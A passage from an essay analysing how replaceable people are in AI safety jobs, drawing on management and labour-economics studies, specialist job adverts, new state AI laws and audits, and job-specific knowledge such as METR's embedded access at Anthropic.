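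Muehlhauser also said that some generalist grantmakers had joined straight from university and directed large sums within 18 months. Coefficient Giving could hire only a limited number of them before it needed more experienced managers, so a lack of managers explains part of the shortage of grantmakers.

### Hundreds of applicants and almost nobody suitable

Management experience is not rare. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) reported that US manufacturing had one front-line supervisor for every ten other workers in 2010, and retail had slightly more. If AI safety organisations reject almost all of their hundreds of applicants, either the work needs something that ordinary managers lack or the employers are bad at finding the right people.

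One explanation is that the work requires both management experience and knowledge of the field, and few people have both, as with Mandarin and AI safety. An employer could then be right to reject nearly every applicant. If 400 people apply to run a fellowship, a quarter of them have managed a team and one in 20 knows AI safety well, about five would have both by chance. In practice there may be only one or two, because people who know the field tend to be young and people with long management careers have mostly spent them elsewhere.

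Knowledge of the field may matter more in AI safety than in business. A company that chooses the wrong products loses customers, but a safety nonprofit can do useless work for years and keep its funding. In the discussion of Kidd's post, one critic argued that leaders therefore need their own understanding of the field's central problems, and blamed a lack of it for poor decisions at some organisations. Another commenter struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation that had started without at least one very experienced co-founder. A course organiser, commenting on *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, had similar trouble filling more junior jobs from outside because knowledge of the field mattered a lot, and found many of the best staff by watching which volunteers got things done.

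The other explanation is that employers misdescribe what they need and recruit from too narrow a circle. Most of the senior staff in the small set of interviews said they usually filled operations and similar jobs through personal connections. They disagreed about whether to look first for commitment to the mission or for professional skill, so the same applicant could look excellent to one employer and unsuitable to another. Managers who had spent their careers inside AI safety also found it hard to interpret experience in consulting, government or industry. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

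Applicants describe the same problem. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a follow-up with 25 new interviews, included 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience, who described entering AI safety as the most complicated career move they had made. Alexander complained that organisations ask urgently for help, receive thousands of applications from very smart people and then want none of them. Employers often describe what they want vaguely. The hiring managers in BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work independently, which would describe many managers outside the field if they took an interest in AI.

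These accounts disagree most directly about how long an outsider takes to learn the field. Several interviewed staff said it takes weeks, but a commenter on the interviews doubted this unless the newcomer got a lot of individual teaching. Nobody seems to have compared how well insiders and outsiders perform in the same job. One successful outsider and one organiser's bad experiences are weak evidence either way.

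The need for field knowledge probably varies by job. A grantmaker has to judge whether a research plan makes sense, and a founder often has nobody to defer to, so both seem to need it. A head of operations can rely on colleagues for it, and so can an executive who works alongside a research director. For the last two jobs, 80,000 Hours' advice to people who have managed 30 or more staff seems right. But the advice comes from a conversation with an employer, and 80,000 Hours gave no examples of outsiders who had succeeded.

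An insider's contribution depends less than one might expect on whether employers are right to prefer insiders, because an employer that overlooks better candidates would not hire them anyway. If a nonprofit would leave its operations post empty for a year because it ignores applicants from outside the field, an insider who takes the job adds a year of work. But the nonprofit could get the same benefit by changing how it recruits. An insider who knows a capable manager in another industry may therefore do as much good by recommending that person, and can then take a different job.

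### What a better supervisor adds

The best measurements of how much managers matter come from ordinary companies. Lazear and colleagues studied a large service company where a computer timed each transaction. They had daily records from 2006 to 2010 for 23,878 workers and 1,940 supervisors, in teams of about nine. Workers changed supervisor every three or four months, so the economists could compare the same person's output under different supervisors.

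Replacing a supervisor at the 10th percentile (worse than 90% of the others) with one at the 90th raised a team's output by slightly more than adding a worker to a team of nine would. The economists also estimated that an average supervisor adds about 18 transactions an hour to a team that handles about 100, or 1.75 times what an average worker produces. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that a supervisor at the 10th percentile is worth as much as a worker at the 90th.

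For replaceability, comparing a supervisor with an average one matters more than comparing them with a bad one. A supervisor at the 90th percentile adds about 6 more transactions an hour than an average one, but about 24 if the team would otherwise have no supervisor. If the assumption about average supervisors holds, being hard to replace therefore makes four times as much difference as being very good at the job.

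The supervisors in the study mostly taught and motivated people, and seldom hired them or assigned tasks, which is closer to a research manager's work than an executive's. Teaching skills and work habits accounted for two thirds of the difference between good and poor supervisors, according to *Researchers*, a summary from Stanford GSB, where Lazear and Shaw worked. A year after a worker moved to another supervisor, only about a quarter of the first supervisor's effect remained, so most of a good research manager's effect may also fade once they leave.

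A good supervisor adds less total output to a small team than to a large one. In the study's main estimate, a supervisor's effect on a team of N people was proportional to N^0.7, because some of the teaching was individual and some reached everybody at once. On that basis, replacing a poor supervisor with a good one would add about half a worker's output in a team of three and slightly more than one worker's in a team of nine. A research nonprofit with a few small teams can therefore expect less from each excellent manager than the headline figure.

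Applying the percentages to research is risky. The service workers repeated similar tasks about ten times an hour, while a researcher may spend six months on a question that a good manager would have advised them to drop. The gap between good and poor managers could therefore be much larger in AI safety, especially where researchers have become managers without wanting to. Experienced researchers may need little supervision, though, which could make the gap smaller. The study suggests that managers differ a great deal, but it cannot show how much a particular research manager adds.

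### When the chief executive is in hospital

The effect of chief executives is harder to measure, because each company has only one and boards often replace them when the company is already doing badly. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, avoided this by studying what happens when a chief executive goes into hospital. They matched Danish medical records with the accounts of 12,753 firms from 1996 to 2012 and compared each firm's results in different years under the same chief executive.

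An executive's ten-day hospital stay reduced the firm's operating profitability by 5.8%, or half a percentage point. For a firm with $10 million in assets, this is a loss of about $50,000. The firms also invested less and grew more slowly. The executives were probably away from work for much longer than ten days, since Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay. In an earlier 2012 version of the study, stays of less than five days had no significant effect.

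The economists checked whether failing firms were making their chief executives ill. The results were similar when they looked only at illnesses that doctors do not link to stress, or only at the deadliest diseases, for which nobody would postpone treatment until a quiet period. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large.

In some ways, the study is more relevant to AI safety nonprofits than research on large public companies is. The firms were mostly small or medium-sized (the 2012 version required at least 20 employees), so they were closer in size to METR than to Google. The effect was larger in fast-growing firms, in industries with highly educated staff and in firms without a board. Many AI safety nonprofits are growing quickly and employ mostly graduates. But a small fall in a firm's output can cause a much larger percentage fall in its profit,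 so a 5.8% loss of profit does not mean that a nonprofit whose director is ill would produce 5.8% less research.

The study measures what a firm loses when its chief executive is temporarily away and nobody permanently takes over. That loss is close to the difference between the executive's value and the value of leaving the post empty over a few weeks or months. A longer vacancy could do more damage, because decisions about funding and hiring can be put off for a month but not for a year. But colleagues could also get better at covering for the missing person.

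*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) examines how share prices reacted when chief executives died. It concludes that chief executives matter but that many reduce the value of their companies, and share prices tended to rise when older ones died. The companies' later performance matched the market's reaction. So a chief executive can be important to an organisation and still do worse than the replacement would. Nonprofits have no share price to show this, and a founder who stays because nobody else seems able to run the organisation may be wrong about that.

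### When a manager lets a team grow

The largest contributions come from managers whose absence would prevent other people from working. Suppose a nonprofit's researchers each produce work worth 50 units a year, and a funder has offered to pay for five more, but the director has no time to recruit them or set up their contracts. A new head of operations would let the nonprofit hire all five, which adds 250 units a year if the post would otherwise stay empty and the five would otherwise do no safety work.

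If a replacement would start after six months, the candidate adds 125 in the first year. This falls to 50 if the five researchers would otherwise each have done safety work worth 30 a year elsewhere, because each then adds only 20 a year by joining. If a replacement could start immediately, the candidate adds only the difference in quality between the two. Lazear and colleagues' figures suggest that an excellent manager raises output by about 6% compared with an average one, which would be about 30 a year for a team producing 500.

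The same person can therefore be worth 250 or 30 a year to the field, depending on whether the organisation is ready to grow and has nobody else to make growth possible. If the five new researchers would be juniors and the nonprofit has no senior scientist to supervise them, hiring a head of operations may add very little until it also hires a senior scientist. Without the offer of funding, the new head of operations would have no new posts to fill.

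A manager's effect can also be negative, because it depends on what the people they help go on to do. One commenter on Kidd's post spent part of 2018 to 2020 helping at workshops meant to recruit people into AI safety. The participant whose plans most clearly changed left their job a few months later and joined OpenAI to make its models more capable. A manager who counted only recruits would have recorded this as a success. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

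Candidates can ask an organisation for specific facts to find out whether its growth depends on them. If it has approved funding and researchers it wants to hire, but has delayed their start dates because nobody can manage them, a capable manager is likely to add much more than their own work. If it can only say that everybody is overworked, the manager will probably make colleagues' jobs easier and their work somewhat better, but another experienced manager could do much the same.

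## Rare technical and legal specialisms, and jobs that need two at once

Very few people have spent years working on defence against chemical weapons, and fewer still have also worked on AI. AI companies now want such people, because a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent. Governments want lawyers and engineers who can enforce new laws on AI. Many of these jobs draw on two fields, and somebody who knows both can look almost impossible to replace, but how hard they really are to replace depends largely on whether two people could share the work.

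### What AI companies ask for

In July 2026, Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). The subjects ranged from explosives and nuclear weapons to financial scams, and pay was in the mid to upper $200,000s. A spokesperson said the job titles had to name the exact harm to attract the right candidates. OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

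The adverts tend to require deep knowledge of the weapon or the organism and are less strict about AI experience. For a biological safety research scientist, Anthropic (2026) required a life-science doctorate or equivalent experience, extensive work in scientific computing, expertise in techniques such as genome editing, and familiarity with biosecurity rules such as the Biological Weapons Convention. It preferred but did not require a background in machine learning. Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) described a suitable candidate as having a relevant doctorate and at least five to eight years in defence against chemical weapons, explosives or both. It also mentioned knowledge of dirty bombs, but not experience of machine learning.

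Other advertised jobs need two specialisms in one person. Anthropic required its *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) to have applied expertise in weapons systems and to understand the law on weapons and their transfer well enough to write policy that works in several countries. OpenAI wanted its *Model Policy Manager* to have strong expertise in chemistry, biology or a related field, and extensive experience of setting and enforcing rules for machine-learning models, which few people outside AI companies have had the chance to gain. It wanted its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* to have at least eight years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and strong skills in operations or programme management. The specialist would lead attempts to get dangerous biological help out of the models, and run a programme that pays outside researchers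 to find ways of doing so.

These lists of qualifications are less strict than they look. OpenAI introduced its list with the words "You might thrive in this role if you". Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, and its advert describing a chemist with a doctorate lists a bachelor's degree or equivalent as the minimum education.

Information security skills are in much wider demand. An analysis cited in the spring 2026 overview of the field's hiring needs found that AI companies asked for them in nearly half of their openings on 80,000 Hours' job board. As in government, candidates who also understand how AI models work are rarer. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* job calls for both kinds of knowledge. The team measures what new models can do and tries to keep the company's protections ahead of them.

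### Jobs created by new AI laws

The EU's AI Act is creating jobs for specialists in AI and in law. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 contract posts for 2027, if the budget allows, to help enforce the Act. It advertised separately for technology specialists, legal officers, operations staff and paralegals. Technology specialists can qualify with any of ten kinds of expertise. These include AI chips and their supply chain, particular dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, and security, including the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

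A legal officer at the AI Office needs a master's degree in law and two years' experience in EU digital, competition or product-safety law, or a bachelor's degree and three years' experience. Either way, the experience must include hands-on compliance work such as audits or investigations. Legal officers must know the legal problems that AI raises but do not have to be able to test a model. Technology specialists do not need a legal background, though it is an advantage. The two work on the same case teams, so the AI Office already divides the job of investigating a company between people from different fields. All of them still need EU citizenship and a second EU language.

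One New York State job combines AI expertise with policy work. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks (their plans for managing severe risks) and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has imposed similar duties since January 2026. In August, the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) advertised for someone to lead policy work on the New York law and manage both AI experts and policy staff. The job required a bachelor's degree and ten years' relevant experience, including three in AI jobs, but a law degree can replace six of the ten years and a doctorate seven.

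An assistant director with this background would understand both groups without doing the expert work of either. As with federal jobs, the pay (here $127,507 to $160,911) probably limits the pool of candidates more than the formal requirements do.

The laws also create work inside the companies, which need people to write a framework that engineers can follow and regulators can check, and to decide whether a strange event is an incident the company must report. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has reasonable grounds to think one has happened. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

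### Who could audit an AI company

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, assesses its internal controls and reports any material deviations.

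Trade groups that opposed the law questioned whether there were enough qualified auditors. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), NetChoice told legislators that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), CCIA asked the governor to find out, before requiring audits, whether credible auditors existed. CTA, a technology trade association, said the market did not yet have enough of them.

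All three groups were lobbying against the audit requirement, and none estimated how many people could do the work. Nobody else seems to have published a figure either. NetChoice and CCIA both wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" for such audits, but in nearly identical sentences, so these are not two independent assessments. The three groups' more specific point, that no body certifies auditors of advanced AI or sets standards for them, is easier to check and is not seriously disputed, but it does not show that few people could do the audits.

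The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the trade groups' argument weak in *Show Your Work* (2026), because auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the audit is fairly modest. The audit checks whether a company has followed its own published framework, not how dangerous a model is or whether the protections are good enough. The center also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill. Both would need auditors, so they presumably expected to find them, although a company may support a law for other reasons.

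The law also judges the auditing firm and not each person in it. The firm needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. An accounting firm could therefore use its own staff to test internal controls and hire AI experts under contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same approach for the more demanding audits it proposes. It says auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and that an organisation missing any of these could subcontract or form a consortium. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI models and might take part in such audits.

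The number of people needed may be small. If ten developers have to comply and each audit takes eight people three months, the work comes to 240 person-months a year, or 20 full-time jobs. The firms would need 80 people at once if every developer wanted its audit in the same quarter. Either number is tiny compared with the accounting profession, but 20 people would be more than half of METR's staff in August.

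Independence requirements could reduce the pool further. The Illinois law excludes auditors with certain financial ties to the developer, and Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditing. These rules are sensible, but many of the people who know most about a company's safety work have worked there or own its shares. An expert with no such ties is harder to replace as an auditor than an equally good expert who recently left OpenAI.

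Even an auditor with rare skills can achieve little if the company's framework is too vague. NYU Stern gave the example of a company writing that it "may also solicit external expert input". No auditor can show that the company has broken that promise. In such cases, improving the framework might do more good than improving the audit.

### Whether one person must know both fields

An expert in two fields is hard to replace if the job needs one person with both kinds of expertise and few other people have both. The adverts suggest that the work often needs less than full expertise in the second field. Anthropic's biological scientist works with machine-learning engineers who train the safety systems, which may be why the company prefers machine-learning experience but doesn't require it. Anthropic's weapons policy manager must understand arms law but can consult the company's legal staff,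 and the specialist who runs OpenAI's biology programme has operations colleagues to help carry it out.

One person may not have to supply both kinds of expertise, even if the work needs them. The best-known argument for this is in the economist Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can study for longer or choose a narrower field, but if they specialise, they need colleagues who know the rest. Jones tested this on the records of inventors with US patents. Over time, inventors were older when they first patented something, switched technical fields less often and worked in larger teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields that built on more previous knowledge.

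If Jones is right, people with expert knowledge of both virology and machine learning should become rarer, and each of them would add more to a job that nobody can split. But the same patent records suggest that people usually cope with complicated work by splitting it. Patents are only partial evidence, since they leave out ideas that nobody had because no one person knew both fields. Most inventors also have months to explain things to each other.

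A lawyer and an engineer who share the job of investigating an AI company must each know enough of the other's subject to notice what matters to their colleague. The AI Office asks for this by requiring legal officers to know about AI's legal problems and seeking technology specialists who can explain complex ideas in clear language. This level of knowledge is much more common than a second specialism, and a good lawyer might reach it in a few months.

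It is also easy to underestimate how many people have both specialisms. The two may be correlated, as in the earlier funnel, and modern biology uses so much computing that many biologists can already program. There is less reason to expect an explosives expert to know machine learning.

### One job, whole and split

Suppose a company wants one person who can both judge biological risks and train the systems that detect them. The job lasts three years and has the same output figures as before (100 a year with the candidate, 80 with a replacement hire and 20 with the post empty). Suppose also that 500 biologists with the right biosecurity knowledge would take such a job, and that one in 25 of them can train models. That leaves 20 qualified people, including the candidate. If each of the other 19 has a 5% chance of being available, there is a 38% chance that none of them is. The candidate adds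 240 over the three years if nobody else is available and 60 if someone is, so the expected contribution is 0.38 × 240 + 0.62 × 60, or about 128.

If the company could split the job, any of the 500 could do the biology, and an engineer already on the staff could train the systems for part of the week. The engineer would have less time for other work, and the two would spend time explaining things to each other. After subtracting the value of the time lost in both ways, the pair's work would be worth 70 a year. About 25 of the other biologists are likely to be available, so the pair could start at once.

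The company would still prefer a replacement with both skills, worth 80 a year. If none is available, it would use the pair and get 210 over three years instead of the 60 it would get from an empty post. In that case the candidate adds 90 instead of 240, which lowers their expected contribution from 128 to 71. They may still do the whole job themselves, but they add less because the company had a reasonable alternative.

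The result depends heavily on how well the pair would do.

| Value of the pair's work per year | What the company does without the candidate | Candidate's expected contribution over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Always uses a pair | 30 |
| 70 | Uses a pair if nobody with both skills is available | 71 |
| 40 | Uses a pair if nobody with both skills is available | 105 |
| 20 | Leaves the post empty if nobody with both skills is available | 128 |

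If two specialists with one skill each would do the job better than the likely replacement, the company would split it between them however many people had both skills, so the candidate adds only the difference between their own work and the pair's. If the pair would be no better than leaving the post empty, the number of people with both skills matters as much as it did in the earlier calculations.

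Splitting the job also opens the biology half to biologists who cannot train models. Such a biologist will probably be easy to replace, because about 25 other candidates are available. If the pair would produce 70 a year with this biologist and 67 with the one who would otherwise be hired, this biologist adds 9 over three years.

Which half of the job is harder to fill can also depend on the employer. A large AI company can fairly easily lend an engineer for two days a week. A biosecurity nonprofit may have no engineer at all, and may find people with machine-learning experience the hardest to hire. It could then easily replace its biologist but not an engineer.

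### Where splitting fails

Some decisions are too urgent for two people to discuss. Anthropic advertised for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* to read people's conversations with its model and quickly judge whether they are doing harmless research or credibly attempting to cause harm. An analyst who knows the company's rules but no chemistry would have to ask a chemist about every doubtful case, and a chemist who does not know the rules might recognise a dangerous question but not know what to do about it. A company that must report an incident within 24 hours also has little time for its engineers to explain it to its lawyers.

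A chemist can make up for some of this by writing down in advance which combinations of questions are worrying, so that analysts with less chemistry can apply those rules to ordinary cases. The chemist then has to judge only the cases that the rules do not cover. An analyst who also knows chemistry well is therefore hardest to replace while the threats are new and nobody has written good rules. Anthropic's chemical weapons manager does both kinds of work, developing safety requirements in advance and responding quickly to dangerous queries that others pass on.

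Classified material makes it harder to split a job between two specialists, because a cleared biologist cannot describe a secret weapons programme to an uncleared engineer. The employer needs two people with clearances instead of one, and the project cannot fully start until both have been cleared. An employer that already has cleared engineers avoids this problem, so a national laboratory can split such a job more easily than a newly formed testing team.

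A small organisation may be unable to pay two specialists. If a think tank has money for one chip export analyst, it has to choose between a hardware engineer who knows some trade law and a trade lawyer who knows some engineering. It could hire the lawyer and pay an engineer for ten days a year, but the engineer would answer only the questions the lawyer thought to ask.

Those missing questions are probably the best reason to want one person with both specialisms. Suppose an AI company promises in its framework to test for dangerous abilities before "deployment". The lawyer takes this to mean public release and finds that the company tested in time. The engineer knows that the company's own staff used the model for three months before the tests, but does not realise that the promise might cover this. The lawyer doesn't ask about internal use, the engineer doesn't mention it, and the audit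 team misses what may be the most important fact about the company. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, and a checklist with that item would have prompted the question.

A checklist can include only gaps that somebody has already noticed. Someone with both specialisms should therefore be most useful at the start, when a regulator or audit team is deciding what to examine. After that, separate specialists can do much of the work. An organisation might need such a person for only six months, so it could borrow one instead of creating a permanent post.

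Senior posts are also hard to divide. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the AI Office in two hiring rounds in 2024. The following year, the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. These jobs were senior as well as specialised, so a shortage of people with two specialisms may not explain the delay. The office could spread technical knowledge across 27 people, but one person has to lead the safety unit and settle disagreements between its experts.

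### Missing experience of government

The field has trouble finding policy staff who understand both AI and government. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 said the main gap among governance candidates was a good knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many candidates with strong technical skills did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differs from the executive branch, what powers regulators have or how officials make policy.

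Candidates can learn some policy knowledge from books, such as which agency regulates what. Employers cared more about skills learned on the job, such as knowing when to raise a proposal, how to work with both political parties and how to get a decision through a bureaucracy. They also wanted people who could write short memos for non-experts, keep good relations with opponents and accept a partial win. In their view, these social skills separated successful policy candidates from strong analysts who struggled. This list is based on very few governance interviews, so it plausibly describes what some employers want but doesn't measure the shortage.

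People with government experience seem to be scarce within AI safety but not in the wider labour market. Many thousands of people have worked for legislators or government departments, and most of them have never considered a job in AI safety. A think tank could pair one of them with a technical researcher, and the two might write a good briefing together. But a legislator's adviser may have only ten minutes and want one person who can explain both what a model can do and which committee could act on it. If the researcher has to check the political answer and reply the next day, the adviser may already be working on something else.

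A former official may learn enough about AI from a short course or fellowship, but a researcher who has never worked in government would need an internship or a job there. MATS's interviewees therefore recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which they considered far more valuable than having them write policy papers on their own. The spring 2026 overview estimated that governance fellowships train several hundred people a year, and that at least a few had accepted fewer people than they had room for.

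A former official who moves into AI safety is likely to be harder to replace than a graduate of a governance fellowship. How much harder depends on whether the employer would recruit from outside the field. If a think tank recruits only from fellowships, its alternative to the former official may be a capable analyst who has never worked in government. If it also advertises to people leaving government, it may find several former officials who could learn enough about AI within a few months.

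## Knowledge and access tied to one job or team

Role specificity is how much a person's value depends on knowledge, relationships or access useful only in one job or team. For example, after three years at a think tank, a former official may know which committee staff return the think tank's calls, which colleague needs an early deadline and why the director dropped last year's proposal. No outsider could know these things on their first day, and most of them are useless to another employer.

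In 1962, the economist Gary Becker drew the standard distinction between general and specific training. General training, such as learning to program, makes a worker more productive at any employer. Specific training, such as learning how one company's safety filters interact, helps only at the employer that provides it. An employer has little reason to pay for general training, because a competitor may hire the worker away. It can recover the cost of specific training because competitors won't pay extra for those skills. People who lose their jobs tend to earn less for years afterwards, which Jäger and Heining describe as consistent with Becker's theory.

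Most experience is partly specific to one job and partly useful elsewhere. An engineer who has built safety filters at one AI company could use some of that knowledge at another, but much less of it at a think tank.

### Joining a job and leaving it

Someone who changes jobs keeps a scarce general qualification, such as senior research experience, but their role-specific knowledge stops being useful. Building that knowledge can also make a person less valuable to other employers, because someone who spends four years mastering one company's internal tools may fall behind on skills wanted elsewhere. They then give up less by staying.

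In the earlier calculations for a three-year job, the candidate produces 100 a year and the replacement hire produces 80. Suppose that anyone who has done the job for a year knows the team and its systems well enough to produce 40 more each year. A new candidate then produces 100 + 140 + 140 = 380 over three years, and a replacement who starts at once produces 80 + 120 + 120 = 320. The candidate still adds 60, because both have to learn the same things.

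Someone who already has the knowledge would produce 140 in each of the next three years, 420 in total. If a replacement with the same ability as before could start immediately, staying adds 100. The extra 40 is the output lost while the newcomer learns.

Role specificity matters slightly more to a new candidate if the job is slow to fill, because the candidate gets a head start on learning it. If the replacement would start after eight months, the job would produce about 253 without the candidate, so joining adds 127 instead of the 100 in the earlier calculation. But staying adds 167 in the same situation, so the gap between staying and joining is still 40.

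These figures leave out what the person could do elsewhere. Two people might each produce 140 a year in their present jobs. For one, the extra 40 comes from general experience that no replacement would have, and for the other it comes from knowledge of the team. Both could move to a similar job, where a replacement who would produce 80 a year is also ready to start.

| Source of the extra 40 a year | Adds by staying three years | Would add in the other job | Difference |
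|---|---|---|---|
| Experience equally useful in both jobs | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the team that a newcomer learns in a year | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Knowledge of the team that no newcomer could learn | 180 | 60 | 120 |

A qualification that is scarce everywhere, such as rare general experience, gives a person no reason to prefer their present job. Someone with job-specific knowledge that a newcomer could learn in a year is easier to replace but still has a reason to stay.

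The loss depends on how the person leaves. If a careful handover cuts the newcomer's learning time from a year to three months, the loss falls from 40 to 10. A regulator's trust and the memory of which experiments failed and why are harder to hand over. Employees can also make themselves hard to replace by never writing anything down, which helps no one.

Long-serving staff may find it hard to judge how replaceable they are. If colleagues bring them every question about an old system, they may conclude that nobody else could answer, when the colleagues may be asking only because it is quicker than reading the code.

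### What firms and inventors lose when a colleague dies

Studies of sudden deaths show what happens when somebody leaves without a handover. Jäger and Heining's study of small German firms excluded anyone who had been in hospital or on long-term sick leave in the previous five years, so that the firms would have had no warning. Before the deaths, pay at these firms had followed the same path as at the comparison firms. The results were similar for weekend deaths, which are less likely to be connected with work.

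The remaining workers' pay rose, which suggests that insiders had something outsiders lacked, but part of the rise could be due to colleagues moving up to fill the gap. Jäger and Heining found larger gains for workers who had ranked below the person who died. The estimated gains for those who had ranked above were also positive, but too imprecise to rule out zero.

The 2024 version of the study estimates that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of their annual salary, a wider range than before. Each replacement also cost more when a firm was hiring faster, so a firm that loses four people in a year can expect to pay more than four times the cost of losing one.

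These costs reflect both knowledge specific to the job and a shortage of qualified workers. When a baker dies, the bakery may struggle because few bakers live nearby, or because this baker knew its ovens. Costs are higher where few people work in the same occupation, which points to scarcity. The fall in other colleagues' pay after a specialist's death could have either cause, since they may have depended on that person or on a skill the firm could not hire for locally. The study has no data on what the firms produced, so it cannot show how much work they lost.

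Evidence on inventors separates the two causes better. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used tax and patent records for all US patent inventors from 1996 to 2012 to compare people whose co-inventor had died prematurely with similar people whose co-inventor had not. A 2015 draft counted 4,714 such deaths. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was down 15%.

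Jaravel and colleagues tested whether the death had harmed the survivor other than through the lost partnership, by disrupting the whole firm, cutting the survivor off from other contacts or depriving them of a more senior person's ideas. They ruled these out as the main cause. The effect came from close-knit teams, and mostly from value that the partners had built up by working together over time. A new partner of equal ability would therefore not have made up for the loss straight away.

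This differs from the finding on eminent life scientists, whose closest collaborators lost no more than others did. Many of those collaborators worked at other universities and mainly lost a source of ideas. An AI safety team that shares code and plans experiments together daily is probably more like a team of inventors. If so, the one-year learning period in the example may be too short for people who work closely with one partner. But the inventor study measures what happened to the survivors, and their employers may have made up some of the lost output by giving work to other people.

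*Filling the Gap* examined 845 unexpected deaths of inventors in company research and found only a moderate fall in their collaborators' productivity. One reason may be that a company with a project to finish partly offsets the loss by giving the remaining people more resources or better conditions.

Some specific knowledge is useful at a new employer. Akerman and Holzheu (2026), in *Lost Knowledge and New Products*, used Swedish records to identify which products workers had made at previous firms. When a worker with average experience of a product died, the firm became about 0.7 percentage points less likely to start making that product, a fall of about 27% from the usual rate. The worker's outside experience was useful because the firm had never made the product itself. For AI safety, this suggests that experience inside an AI company could be especially valuable to an organisation that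 otherwise lacks it.

### Safety jobs that AI companies fill from inside

The leading AI companies have separate jobs for researching safety methods and for putting those methods into products. They fill the product jobs mainly with their own engineers because, according to MATS, these engineers already understand the company's systems and production standards. Someone from a research fellowship has a better chance of getting a safety research job, especially if they know how to evaluate language models or are strongly committed to the mission.

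The people qualified for the product jobs already work at the company, though an outsider could easily conclude that almost nobody is qualified. Suppose 2,000 engineers at a company know its systems well enough, and one in 100 would like to move into safety. The company then has 20 internal volunteers, and the one it picks adds little more than the difference between their work and the next volunteer's. If only one engineer volunteers, that person adds much more. The product work they leave may suffer, but that doesn't set back safety.

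The number of engineers who want to move into these jobs matters more than the number who have the skills. A company where people see safety work as a step down may have plenty of qualified engineers and no volunteers. A manager there who persuades five good engineers to apply could contribute more than any single outside hire.

Employers told MATS that candidates needed to be able to understand existing infrastructure quickly and work in large codebases. They suggested letting fellows practise together on shared computing clusters with code for large models. This would teach them how to learn someone else's system. Fellows would still have to learn the company's own code, but that might take three months instead of a year.

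### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Access to a company's internal systems can also make a person valuable in only one job. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

An equally good evaluator without this access can test only what the company chooses to release or show them, so the six people are hard for outsiders to replace in the short run. But the access came through METR's arrangement with Anthropic. If one of the six left, a successor agreed on by both organisations could have the same access, and METR would lose mainly that person's knowledge of whom to ask and where to look.

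Someone applying to METR should not count the access that comes with the job as part of their own contribution, because whoever was hired instead would be just as likely to get it. Someone who had spent a year at Anthropic would know things that a newcomer did not, which would be a reason to stay.

METR may not want its staff to become too specialised in one company. Evaluators who work with the same company for years learn more about it but may also come to see the people they are judging as colleagues. Moving evaluators between companies would protect their independence, but they would know less about each one.

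Joe Benton's move from Anthropic's safety team to METR in late August 2026 shows how knowledge gained at one employer can keep its value at another. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argued that governments would not find the will to slow AI development while outsiders could not see what the most advanced systems were doing. At METR, Benton planned to help show that independent checks are possible. An ordinary employer might have little use for knowledge of how Anthropic's safety team works, but it is very useful to an organisation that assesses AI companies. Because AI companies change quickly, some of this knowledge would go out of date during a waiting period of the kind that Brundage and colleagues recommended for auditors.

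### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before publicly resigning in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that neither company was acting responsibly. By his account, Anthropic staff understood the risks but believed they had to win the race because no competitor would be as careful.

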